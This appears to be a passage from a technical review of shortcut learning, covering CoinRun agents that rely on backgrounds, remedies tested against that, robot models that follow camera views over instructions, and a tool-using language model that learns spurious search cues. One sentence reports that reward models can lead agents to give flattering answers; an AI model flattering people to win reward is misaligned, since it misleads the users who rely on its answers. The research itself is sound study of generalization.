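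If the same dynamics hold in CoinRun, an agent that first learns to run right and later trains on moved coins might keep some of its tendency to head for the end of the level. Mixing moved coins into training from the start, as Langosco and colleagues did, would avoid giving that behavior the advantage of being learned first. No one seems to have compared the two approaches in CoinRun.

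## Training methods meant to stop reliance on backgrounds

Adding training levels makes the background less predictive of what comes next, but a designer may not have more levels. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a better agent on the levels they have. Most of them report only the score on new levels, which can rise for reasons unrelated to the background. To show that an agent relies less on the background, an experimenter has to change the background and keep the layout the same.

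### Penalties, noise and colored rectangles

Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard methods for improving generalization on IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 levels of the original CoinRun. Agents trained without these methods completed about 80% of new levels.

The first methods came from image classification. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimizes, which keeps the weights small. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Batch normalization rescales the activity in each layer to a standard average and spread. The researchers also used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data, by covering parts of each image with rectangles of random size and color.

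All four methods raised the score on new levels, though dropout helped less than the L2 penalty. Combining the rectangles, batch normalization and the L2 penalty was only slightly better than using one of them alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that the three may address similar causes of overfitting.

Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. The researchers did this either by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one or by giving it a larger bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the L2 penalty, so the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers had little success combining either method with the other remedies, and they did not know why.

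Random actions during training are unlikely to stop an agent from relying on backgrounds. They disrupt a memorized sequence of moves, but the background still shows where the agent is in the level.

Lee and colleagues tested most of these methods more directly by training each agent on a single level and then changing only that level's background. The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts over three runs.

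| Method added to PPO | Training background | Unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 34.6 |
| Dropout | 100 | 25.3 |
| L2 penalty | 98.3 | 34.1 |
| Batch normalization | 93.3 | 31.5 |
| Colored rectangles | 100 | 41.9 |
| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 100 | 43.1 |
| Random first layer | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random first layer with feature matching | 100 | 78.1 |

The L2 penalty and batch normalization, which had helped on new levels, did not help with new backgrounds. Training with the colored rectangles raised the score by seven points, not much more than the variation between runs. Training on one level is an extreme case, and these methods might reduce reliance on backgrounds more with 500 levels. Still, the result suggests that a better score on new levels should not be taken as evidence that an agent has stopped using the background.

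### Why the choice of what to hide matters

The earlier worked example suggests why a penalty on the weights is not enough. The observation contained the right action *x* and a background slot holding 3*x*, so with one training level, any weights with *w* + 3*b* = 1 were correct. The squares of the intended weights, 1 and 0, add up to 1, while the squares of the weights gradient descent finds, 0.1 and 0.3, add up to only 0.1. An L2 penalty therefore favors the solution that relies mostly on the background.

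The penalty does reduce the noise from random starting weights that Song and colleagues described, because it shrinks weights that ordinary training never changes.

Song and colleagues also note that penalizing only the weights applied to the background would easily solve the problem in their artificial tasks, because the background always occupies the same part of the input. CoinRun has no such fixed division, since a given pixel may show a cloud at one moment and a saw at the next.

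Hiding part of the input can work better than a penalty. If the program sets the background slot to zero in a random 10% of observations, the only weights that are right both with and without the slot are 1 on the intended feature and 0 on the background. The agent therefore learns the intended rule even from one level.

But suppose the program can't tell the signal from the background and hides each of them independently 10% of the time. No weights then give the right output in every case, and the lowest average squared error comes from weights of about 0.53 on the signal and 0.18 on the background. On a new background, the output is 53% of *x*. This is much better than the original 10%, because the background's larger numbers no longer give it a larger share of the output. About half of the output still comes from the background during training, since the background is the only guide when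 the signal is hidden. Colored rectangles resemble this second case because they cover saws as well as clouds.

### A random first layer

The most successful method in the table, from Lee and colleagues, puts an extra convolutional layer in front of the network and gives it new random weights at every training iteration. The layer's filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels, so they change colors and fine textures across the whole picture but barely move the edges of objects such as saws and ledges. The layer leaves the image unchanged 10% of the time, because training on altered images alone can be difficult.

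The loss that the network minimizes has two parts:

*L* = *L*_policy + *β* ‖*h*(*f*(*s*)) − *h*(*s*)‖²

Here *s* is the original image, *f*(*s*) is the altered one, and *h* is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. *L*_policy is the usual policy loss, computed on altered images. The feature-matching term, which has a weight *β* of 0.002, is small when the network produces similar features for the same scene in different colors. At test time, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten randomly altered versions of each image.

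Success on unseen backgrounds rose from 34.6% to 78.1%, and nearly all of the gain came from the random layer itself. This is good evidence that the agent became less dependent on one particular background, but it doesn't show how. The agent may have used the scenery less, or the unfamiliar colors may have interfered less with its detection of objects. The agent also may not have learned what a saw is, because the layout never changed and it could have jumped at memorized places along the ledges.

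Lee and colleagues also checked whether the network's features depended on the scenery. They recorded people playing with different backgrounds. For a frame in one recording, they found the frame in another recording with the most similar features, then searched the first recording for the best match to that second frame. If the features reflect the situation and not the scenery, the search should return to the starting frame or one next to it. It did so for 68% of frames with the random layer, compared with 19% for plain PPO.

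In a larger experiment, agents trained on 500 levels that used half of the game's themes were tested on 1,000 levels that used the other half. Agents trained with colored rectangles completed 39.8% of the test levels, and those trained with the random layer completed 58.7%. The test levels had new layouts as well as new scenery, so the gain could have come from better handling of either.

Randomizing colors should cause problems when color matters to the task. Lee and colleagues tested a level with a gold coin to collect and a silver one to avoid, and their agent still learned the task. They explain that the agent could use other cues, such as location. Relying on location works on a single fixed layout, but it is also a shortcut and would fail if the coins swapped places.

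### Swapping neighboring features

Bertoin and Rachelson alter the network's internal features instead of the image, using the swapping layer mentioned earlier, channel-consistent local permutation (CLOP). They place it after the last convolutional layer, where they expect features to represent whole objects. If an enemy moves slightly, the correct action usually stays the same, so a small shift in these features gives the policy a new example with the same correct action.

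During training, the layer carries out these steps on each pass:

1. Put all the positions in the feature maps in a random order.
2. For each position in turn, pick one of its direct neighbors at random.
3. With probability *α*, swap the contents of the two positions in every channel at once.

Moving all the channels together keeps an object's features in the same place. If one channel detects "gray" and another detects "round," a gray, round object is still both after the swap. A feature usually stays close to where it started, though repeated swaps can occasionally move it far. The layer does nothing at test time. Bertoin and Rachelson set *α* to 0.3 for CoinRun and as high as 0.8 for some other Procgen games. The layer added about a minute to a training run of 2 hours and 40 minutes.

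CLOP reduced the generalization gap in 15 of the 16 Procgen games, although the return on new levels also fell in three of those. Its largest improvement was in BigFish, where the return on new levels rose from 4.3 to 19.2. In CoinRun it rose only from 9.0 to 9.1, which the researchers call equivalent performance.

Versions of the layer that moved each channel separately or swapped distant positions also generalized better than plain PPO. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from disturbing the features, rather than from imitating small movements of objects.

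Bertoin and Rachelson attribute CLOP's success to weakening the link between background features and the policy's output. They did not test this by changing only the background. The layer should weaken rules that depend on a cloud's exact position but would do little about a cue that covers a wide area. If the whole sky is purple, swapping neighboring patches of sky changes nothing, so the agent can still use the color to recognize the level.

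### Keeping only the updates that levels agree on

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, leave the data alone and filter the updates to the weights. Each training level has its own gradient, which indicates whether raising or lowering a weight would reduce the error on that level. Ordinary training averages these gradients, so one level with a large gradient can change a weight that is useless on the others. The researchers' AND-mask allows the change only if enough levels agree on its direction:

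|Σₑ sign(*g*ₑ)| ≥ *τ* *d*

Here *g*ₑ is the gradient for the weight on level *e*, *d* is the number of levels, and *τ* is a threshold between 0 and 1. With ten levels and a threshold of 0.6, the gradients on at least eight levels must have the same sign, because 8 − 2 = 6.

In the worked example, the mask leads to the intended solution. Ordinary training on nine levels gives the signal a weight of 0.5. Each background slot is active on only one of the nine levels, so the mask blocks its updates at any threshold above 1/9. The signal's updates have the same direction on all nine levels, so its weight rises to 1.

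That result holds only if the background weights start at zero. Otherwise, the mask also prevents training from correcting them, and an L2 penalty helps by shrinking them. Parascandolo and colleagues found that the mask worked most reliably with a weight penalty, which fits this explanation.

One experiment with the AND-mask used artificial data from 32 sources. Two of the inputs formed interlocking spirals that indicated the right class in every source but were hard to learn. The other inputs indicated the class by a simple rule that differed from source to source. At test time, the simple inputs were random. Networks trained with dropout, weight penalties or batch normalization did no better than guessing, while networks trained with the AND-mask could reach perfect accuracy. Without the mask, networks first learned the spirals when the number of sources reached 1,024. This is direct evidence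 that the mask can stop a network from using a shortcut, but the experiment did not involve a game.

In the CoinRun experiment, Parascandolo and colleagues trained a network by imitation instead of reward. They first trained an expert agent with PPO on the full range of levels. They then collected 1,000 frames from each of 64 levels, along with the expert's action probabilities, and trained the network to reproduce those probabilities. Each batch came from a single level, so the mask used a running average to compare gradient signs over time. In the best runs, this average covered roughly the last three to seven batches.

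The researchers then tested the networks on 2,000 frames, each from a different new level. The networks trained with the mask matched the expert more closely than those trained without it. But the new levels differed in both layout and scenery, so the improvement does not show that the networks used the background less. The networks never played the game. All the test frames came from the expert's play, so the test did not include the unusual positions an imitator might reach after a mistake.

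Agreement between levels is also an imperfect sign that a feature is sound. If only a few levels contain a certain hazard, only those levels provide gradients for detecting it, and the AND-mask might block those gradients. Parascandolo and colleagues think the AND-mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

### Different networks, same training score

Network design affects generalization even when the training method stays the same. Cobbe and colleagues built IMPALA-Large, a version of IMPALA-CNN with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels. (A residual block adds its input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train.) IMPALA-Large did better than IMPALA-CNN when both trained on 500 levels.

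Song and colleagues trained a wider range of networks, most of them designed to classify photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. The table gives some of the results, rounded to the nearest half point.

| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Relational Memory Core (attention applied to raw pixels) | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| VGG-16 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| AlexNet | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 10.0 | 4.5 |
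| ResNet, 50 layers | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| ResNet, 101 layers | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| IMPALA-Large with batch normalization | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Inception-v4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Inception-ResNet | 10.0 | 6.5 |

The training scores are almost identical, but the scores on new levels range from 2.5 to 6.5. Networks that perform similarly well in training can therefore learn very different things. Depth alone does not explain the range, since tripling the number of layers in ResNet had no clear effect.

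Song and colleagues tested whether some networks are less able to memorize backgrounds by training them on artificial control tasks with only the background part of each observation visible. No policy could generalize from the background alone, so success in training measured memorization. In one task, Nature-CNN memorized 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN memorized 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-Large could not memorize even 2. IMPALA-Large has the most parameters of the three and generalizes best in CoinRun. The researchers suggest that its extra residual blocks act as implicit regularization, steering training away from memorized solutions without an explicit penalty.

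The limits found in the artificial task clearly do not carry over to CoinRun, which weakens this explanation. IMPALA-CNN agents can master 100 CoinRun levels and still fail a third of new ones, so they must be able to learn a lot that is specific to their training levels. Residual connections also can't be the whole explanation for the scores in the table, because Inception-v4 has none and came second. A network that has difficulty memorizing backgrounds might still use them when they are only one of several cues.

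Song and colleagues also found that wider and deeper fully connected networks did better in CoinRun. Those networks trained on unlimited levels, so the result is weak evidence about reliance on the scenery of a small training set.

### Selecting parts of the picture

An agent can't use scenery that it never receives. The difficulty is working out which parts of the picture it can do without.

One approach uses the agent's own saliency maps. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, train a network *Q*(*s*, *a*) that estimates the return from taking action *a* when the image is *s*. They compute which pixels most affect this estimate and make a mask *M* that keeps only the most important ones. Training then includes an extra loss,

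*L*_C = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s* ⊙ *M*, *a*))²

which is small when the estimate stays the same after the other pixels have gone. A second extra loss trains the network to predict the mask from an altered version of the image. This encourages features that indicate the important pixels even when the picture's appearance changes.

Bertoin and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Training used a fixed background. In the hardest test, videos replaced the background, the ground and the shadows. The method averaged 748 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 468 for the next best method. The two extra losses worked much better together than alone, as the average was 362 with only the first and 375 with only the second.

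The score shows that the agents coped with new backgrounds. However, a background that never changes in training gives an agent no information about its progress, so the test mainly measured resistance to distraction. The scenery in CoinRun's training levels does give an agent this information. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on the first saliency maps being reasonably good. The attribution maps of the 100-level CoinRun agent highlighted background objects, and the extra loss could strengthen the shortcut in an agent like that.

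*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduces OCCAM, which detects objects and blanks out every pixel outside the boxes around them. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and simpler ones replace each object with a plain box. The researchers tested OCCAM on Atari games but not on CoinRun.

Blüml and colleagues used the Pong test in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so agents can no longer rely on its position. Agents trained on ordinary images scored 21 in the normal game and −4.38 in the altered one. Agents shown the objects without the background scored 21 and 20, which shows that they relied less on the opponent's position.

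The reason masking helped is less clear. The opponent is an object, so the mask leaves it visible, and Pong's background is nearly empty anyway. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masking, together with a convolutional network's focus on small areas, leads the agent to use the ball, which is next to the agent's paddle when the ball matters most. But the agents trained on ordinary images also had convolutional networks. Each kind of agent had only three training runs, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

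Removing the background can also create a shortcut. In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies along a river and has to avoid the banks, which the masks removed. Agents trained with masks still scored about 8,000, apparently because they had learned the river's course during training. When the experimenters changed the river's shape, these agents' scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,900. The scores of agents that could see the river fell only from about 7,800 to 6,700.

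CoinRun would pose the same problem, since ledges and lava pits are part of the terrain. A detector that looks for motion would also be a poor choice. The screen follows the character, so the scenery moves across it too.

A third approach trains the network to select its own inputs. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, by Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), points out that when earlier versions use a separate network to choose which pixels to hide based on the whole image, that network can also overfit and may hide the wrong pixels on a new level.

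Horsch and colleagues use an attention network, which divides the picture into patches and combines information from pairs of them. For each pair, the network calculates a probability of keeping the connection and then keeps or cuts it at random. In the first layer, this probability depends only on the two patches, so a change elsewhere in the picture has no effect on it. Information can also travel indirectly, for example from a cloud to a ledge and from there to the output, so the researchers count all the open paths through the network. An extra loss pushes this number toward a target, usually 5% of the maximum:

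*L*_mask = (0.05 − open paths / possible paths)²

The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on 100 other levels. The method generalized significantly better than plain PPO and than an agent with a separate masking network. The gain was large in Dodgeball, where the researchers expected the right action to depend on only a few parts of the picture.

However, a higher return does not show which inputs the agent stopped using. The extra loss limits how much information gets through, regardless of its kind. One patch of distinctive sky may be enough to identify a level, while planning a jump may require several patches showing the ledge, saw and character. With few training levels, the extra loss could therefore lead the agent to rely on the sky.

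### Why CoinRun scores are a weak test

Bertoin and Rachelson compared several methods on Procgen CoinRun with 200 easy training levels and 25 million steps. The maximum return is 10. The numbers after ± are standard deviations between runs.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 9.0 ± 0.1 |
| CLOP | 9.9 ± 0.1 | 9.1 ± 0.1 |
| Random first layer with feature matching | 9.6 ± 0.6 | 9.3 ± 0.4 |
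| IDAAC, which separates the policy from the value function | 9.8 ± 0.1 | 9.4 ± 0.1 |

Four other methods in the comparison scored between 8.6 and 9.0 on new levels, no better than PPO. Adding CLOP to IDAAC gave 9.2 ± 0.5, so there is no sign that their benefits are additive.

PPO leaves little room for improvement on CoinRun. It already collects the coin on nine new levels out of ten, compared with about five for a policy that can't see the game. A better method can make a much larger difference on BigFish, where PPO's return falls from 18.1 on the training levels to 4.3 on new ones.

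Small differences are also hard to measure. CLOP's advantage over PPO is one extra coin per 100 levels. An experimenter would have to test each agent on about 7,000 levels to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 91% one with reasonable confidence. That figure accounts only for chance in the choice of test levels, and results also vary between training runs of the same method. IDAAC's advantage of four coins per 100 levels is more convincing.

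PPO may lose part of the remaining point for reasons other than reliance on backgrounds, such as unfamiliar layouts. Even a method that completely stopped agents from using backgrounds might therefore gain only a fraction of a point.

The benefit of the random first layer depends heavily on the test. It raised the success rate by more than 43 percentage points when Lee and colleagues changed only the background, but its return in the table is just 0.3 above PPO's, or three more coins per 100 levels. The number of training levels probably explains part of the difference, since agents trained on 200 levels had already seen many backgrounds. The method did badly in other Procgen games, with a return of 0.6 in BigFish compared with PPO's 4.3.

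IDAAC has the highest CoinRun score in the table, but the score can't show whether it collects more coins because it ignores the backgrounds. Changing only the backgrounds, as Lee and colleagues did, would test that directly.

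## The same failure in robots and language-model agents

Systems larger than CoinRun agents also rely on incidental details, and the clearest cases are robots that take written instructions. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations (recordings of a robot doing the task correctly).

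In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose robot models in a simulator. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task came from one part of their training data and the Coke task from another.

### Robot data in separate pieces

The three models were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings that many groups made independently. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its datasets and found little variety within each, because it is hard to keep changing the room and the cameras. Most have fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one dataset. The look of a scene therefore indicates which dataset it came from, which narrows down the task.

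Xing and colleagues analyzed a simple case with two equally large datasets that have no tasks or camera views in common. Within each dataset, the view is independent of the task. The link between view and task across the whole collection is then

normalized mutual information = 4 / (*C* + 4)

The measure is 0 if view and task are independent and 1 if each determines the other. *C* measures the variety within the datasets. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the views and one for the tasks in each dataset. An entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely options and 2 bits for four. If each dataset has one view and one task, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four views and four tasks, *C* is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

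Even then, the view reveals with certainty which dataset a recording came from. Variety helps because knowing the dataset still leaves four possible tasks, so the robot needs the instruction to choose among them.

A second formula gives an upper limit on the link between view and task when the datasets overlap. The limit is zero if both datasets contain all the same views and tasks, but the actual link can be higher if the proportions differ. Suppose 99% of the first dataset's recordings use the left camera and 99% show task A, while 99% of the second's use the right camera and 99% show task B. Each dataset contains both views and both tasks, so the formula gives zero, but the true value is about 0.86. The formula holds if the shared views and tasks are equally common in both datasets.

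### Swapping the camera views

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They built two training sets, each pairing a range of camera angles with certain starting positions of a bowl. At test time they swapped the pairings.

When the two ranges were narrow and far apart, the models followed the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the models' reliance on this shortcut and led to some success. Adding more bowl positions to each set also helped, except for a model that received no instructions.

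More variety can also make generalization worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own angle, one model's success on new combinations fell to zero. CoinRun's generator avoids this problem because it picks the scenery without regard to the layout.

The researchers then trained π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, on a real arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. For the test, they swapped the cameras. People scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise.

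| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images of each scene from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though its demonstrations never showed either bag from the other camera. They did pair one instruction with both views. They also added training data, which may account for part of the gain. With ten trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance.

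Tong and colleagues found that training on videos with generated backgrounds improved robots' success in new settings, but that too large a share of these videos made the policies less stable.

### Learning by imitation

These robot models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations and had no critic, so the need to predict future reward cannot explain their shortcuts. Policy confounding does not apply directly either, because the robot's behavior does not change a fixed set of recordings. But the habits of the people who made the recordings can have a similar effect.

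As in CoinRun, gradient descent gives weight to any feature that reduces the error, and more weight to features with larger values. Xing and colleagues show this for a linear model, where the first update to a feature's weight is larger when the datasets differ more on that feature. The datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their instructions, which favors visual shortcuts.

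Imitation also gives a robot little reason to read an instruction that it could guess from the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, and *APT* (2026) both derive a limit on what the instruction can add:

benefit of reading the instruction ≤ *H*(instruction | scene)

The right side of the inequality is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If a scene comes with one instruction 99% of the time and a single other instruction 1% of the time, reading the instruction can reduce the average error by at most 0.08 bits. If four instructions are equally common in that scene, the limit is 2 bits. *APT* argues that when the limit is low, training tends toward the policy that ignores the instruction because it is simpler, but this doesn't follow from the inequality.

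Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions, and it completed 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. In a part of LIBERO where the same objects are used for several tasks, the model without instructions completed 9.8% of attempts and the model with them completed 97.4%. The first comparison shows that a model can do nearly as well on the usual test without instructions, but it doesn't show that a model trained with instructions ignores them.

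Whether a model takes the shortcut also depends on its design. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own angle. When they swapped the angles, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed the right task only 10% of the time. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language component with an earlier version, the model attempted the wrong task in 45% of trials.

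The researchers also ran a test closer to CoinRun. In training, a brown background always went with placing a block on the left, and a white one with placing it on the right. After they swapped the backgrounds, π0 followed the background every time.

### Separating the task from the view

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a remedy called Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead, or DILL. The researchers trained models on ten LIBERO tasks, five filmed only from the left and five only from the right, and then swapped the views. A standard model never completed the commanded task and did a task associated with the view 73% of the time.

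DILL first trains two video encoders, networks that summarize a clip as a list of numbers. One, the task encoder, learns to give similar summaries to the same clip before and after a change of viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. The other learns to give similar summaries to different clips that have undergone the same change. An extra loss penalizes information that appears in both summaries.

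The robot model then learns to predict the task encoder's summary of the next few moments and chooses its action partly from that prediction. Another loss discourages the model's features of the present scene from containing the second encoder's information. The robot doesn't need either encoder after training.

| Version | Success, training views | Success, swapped views | Wrong task, swapped views |
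|---|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| With altered videos added | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Separated features, no prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Separating features accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without prediction, the robot did slightly better on swapped views and worse on the training views. The altered videos alone had little effect, probably because they came from other datasets, so the camera angle still predicted the task in the recordings of these ten tasks. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, the generated images broke that correlation directly.

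Kim and colleagues trained a real robot arm on demonstrations that were always filmed from the left when the instruction involved a red target and from the right when it involved a blue one. After they swapped the views, standard imitation succeeded 29.7% of the time and DILL 80.2%, and with DILL the robot no longer chose the wrong target. A version that used the task encoder's summary of the present instead of the future reached 83.3%.

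DILL requires a designer to list in advance which changes should not matter, and that list included viewpoint. When a benchmark changed the instructions, DILL's success rate fell from 81.6% to 2.9%, while one competing model still reached 70.5%. The robot had learned to follow familiar instructions from an unfamiliar angle, which is a narrower skill than understanding instructions in general.

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy makes the visual cue unstable during training. A small classifier learns to identify the task from the visual features, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make that identification harder. For π0, the rate at which it performed the wrong task fell from 99% to 0%, and its success rate rose from 0% to 48%. For its successor, π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs.

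After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the visual features. The network had kept the information about the view, but its policy now relied on the instruction.

### Looking at one place and reaching for another

A robot can also locate an object correctly and still reach for the place where it used to be. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of six models reached almost exclusively for the old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

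Attention weights control how much one part of a model's input contributes to the processing of another. In the robot model π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new place, but the arm did not usually go there. A map of this attention would therefore be misleading about where the arm would go.

The instruction can affect the action through the image features, which help locate the object, or through a direct connection. The researchers then cut each route separately. Under a stricter count, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 trials. Cutting the image route reduced this to 0, and cutting the direct connection raised it to 64. The model did use the image, but the direct connection usually sent the arm to the old location. When the object had not moved, the model reached it in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct connection, so ordinary tests would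 not reveal the conflict.

Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised success on a larger set of such tests from 16.6% to 40.8%. This failure is more like the one with the moved coin than the one with the CoinRun backgrounds, because the object and its location always appeared together in training.

### A text cue that triggers web searches

The closest experiment with language models does use reinforcement learning. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm was GRPO, which, unlike PPO, has no critic. The model attempts each question several times, and GRPO reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average.

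The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 math questions, which usually call for code. The researchers added a cue to every factual question but to no math questions. In separate runs, the cue was a line naming a made-up web index as the source, a "reference" label, or a request to put the final answer between answer tags. They then tested the model on math questions with and without the cue.

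| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% |
| Reference label | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% |

The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of easier ones. Adding a cue to the test questions changed the search rate by less than two points for models trained without one, so the association came from training. The table doesn't show how often a search replaced running code and how often the model did both. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index cue and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would hardly reveal the extra searches.

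In the opposite arrangement, the cue looked like part of a programming file and appeared on the math questions, and it led to few extra Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, since accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training while accuracy on math stayed at 45–50%. But the model could already solve about half the math problems. It may instead learn to associate a cue with behavior that training is strengthening, whether or not it was already competent.

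The cue's meaning mattered too. When the researchers put the programming cues on the factual questions instead, searches on math problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. With the answer-tag cue, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the cued training questions were factual, about 12 when 80% or 90% were, and zero when 70% were. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

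To fix this, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. The cue then raised searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on math did not fall. They report these results only for math questions, so it is unclear whether the model also searched less when it needed to search.

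The reward in these experiments was sound, but language models often train on a learned reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. According to *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), such models can favor long or flattering answers because the preferred answers in their training data tended to have those traits. An agent that learns to flatter is pursuing a spurious target, even if it reads every question correctly.

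### Where the comparison with CoinRun breaks down

| | CoinRun agent with few levels | Robot model | Tool-using language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the background | The background itself | Camera angle or background | Text cue |
| In place of a level | One generated layout | A task filmed in one setting | One training question |
| In place of a new level | Another layout from the generator | A familiar task in another task's setting | A math question with the cue |
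| What training rewards | Reaching the coin | Matching the demonstration | A correct final answer |
| Failure | Often misses the coin | Does another task | Makes an unneeded search |

The robots and the language model learned shortcuts in the strict sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because they failed when experimenters deliberately broke a link that had held throughout training. A CoinRun agent that relies on backgrounds, by contrast, fails on ordinary new levels.

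The robots also kept their skills but carried out a task other than the one commanded, which is closer to goal misgeneralization than to the failures of the 100-level agent. They used a shortcut in place of the command, whereas the CoinRun agent used one in place of information about where it was and what lay ahead.

The two systems also differ in prior knowledge. A CoinRun network starts from random weights, so it has no associations with clouds before training. The language model already associated some phrases with searching, which probably explains why a cue about web sources had a much larger effect than one about code.

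The language model also needed little repetition. It made about 15 attempts at each question, while a CoinRun agent with 100 training levels plays each level about 20,000 times. The 500 questions shared one cue, so the model could learn the association without memorizing any of them, whereas the scenery in Song and colleagues' framework differs from level to level.
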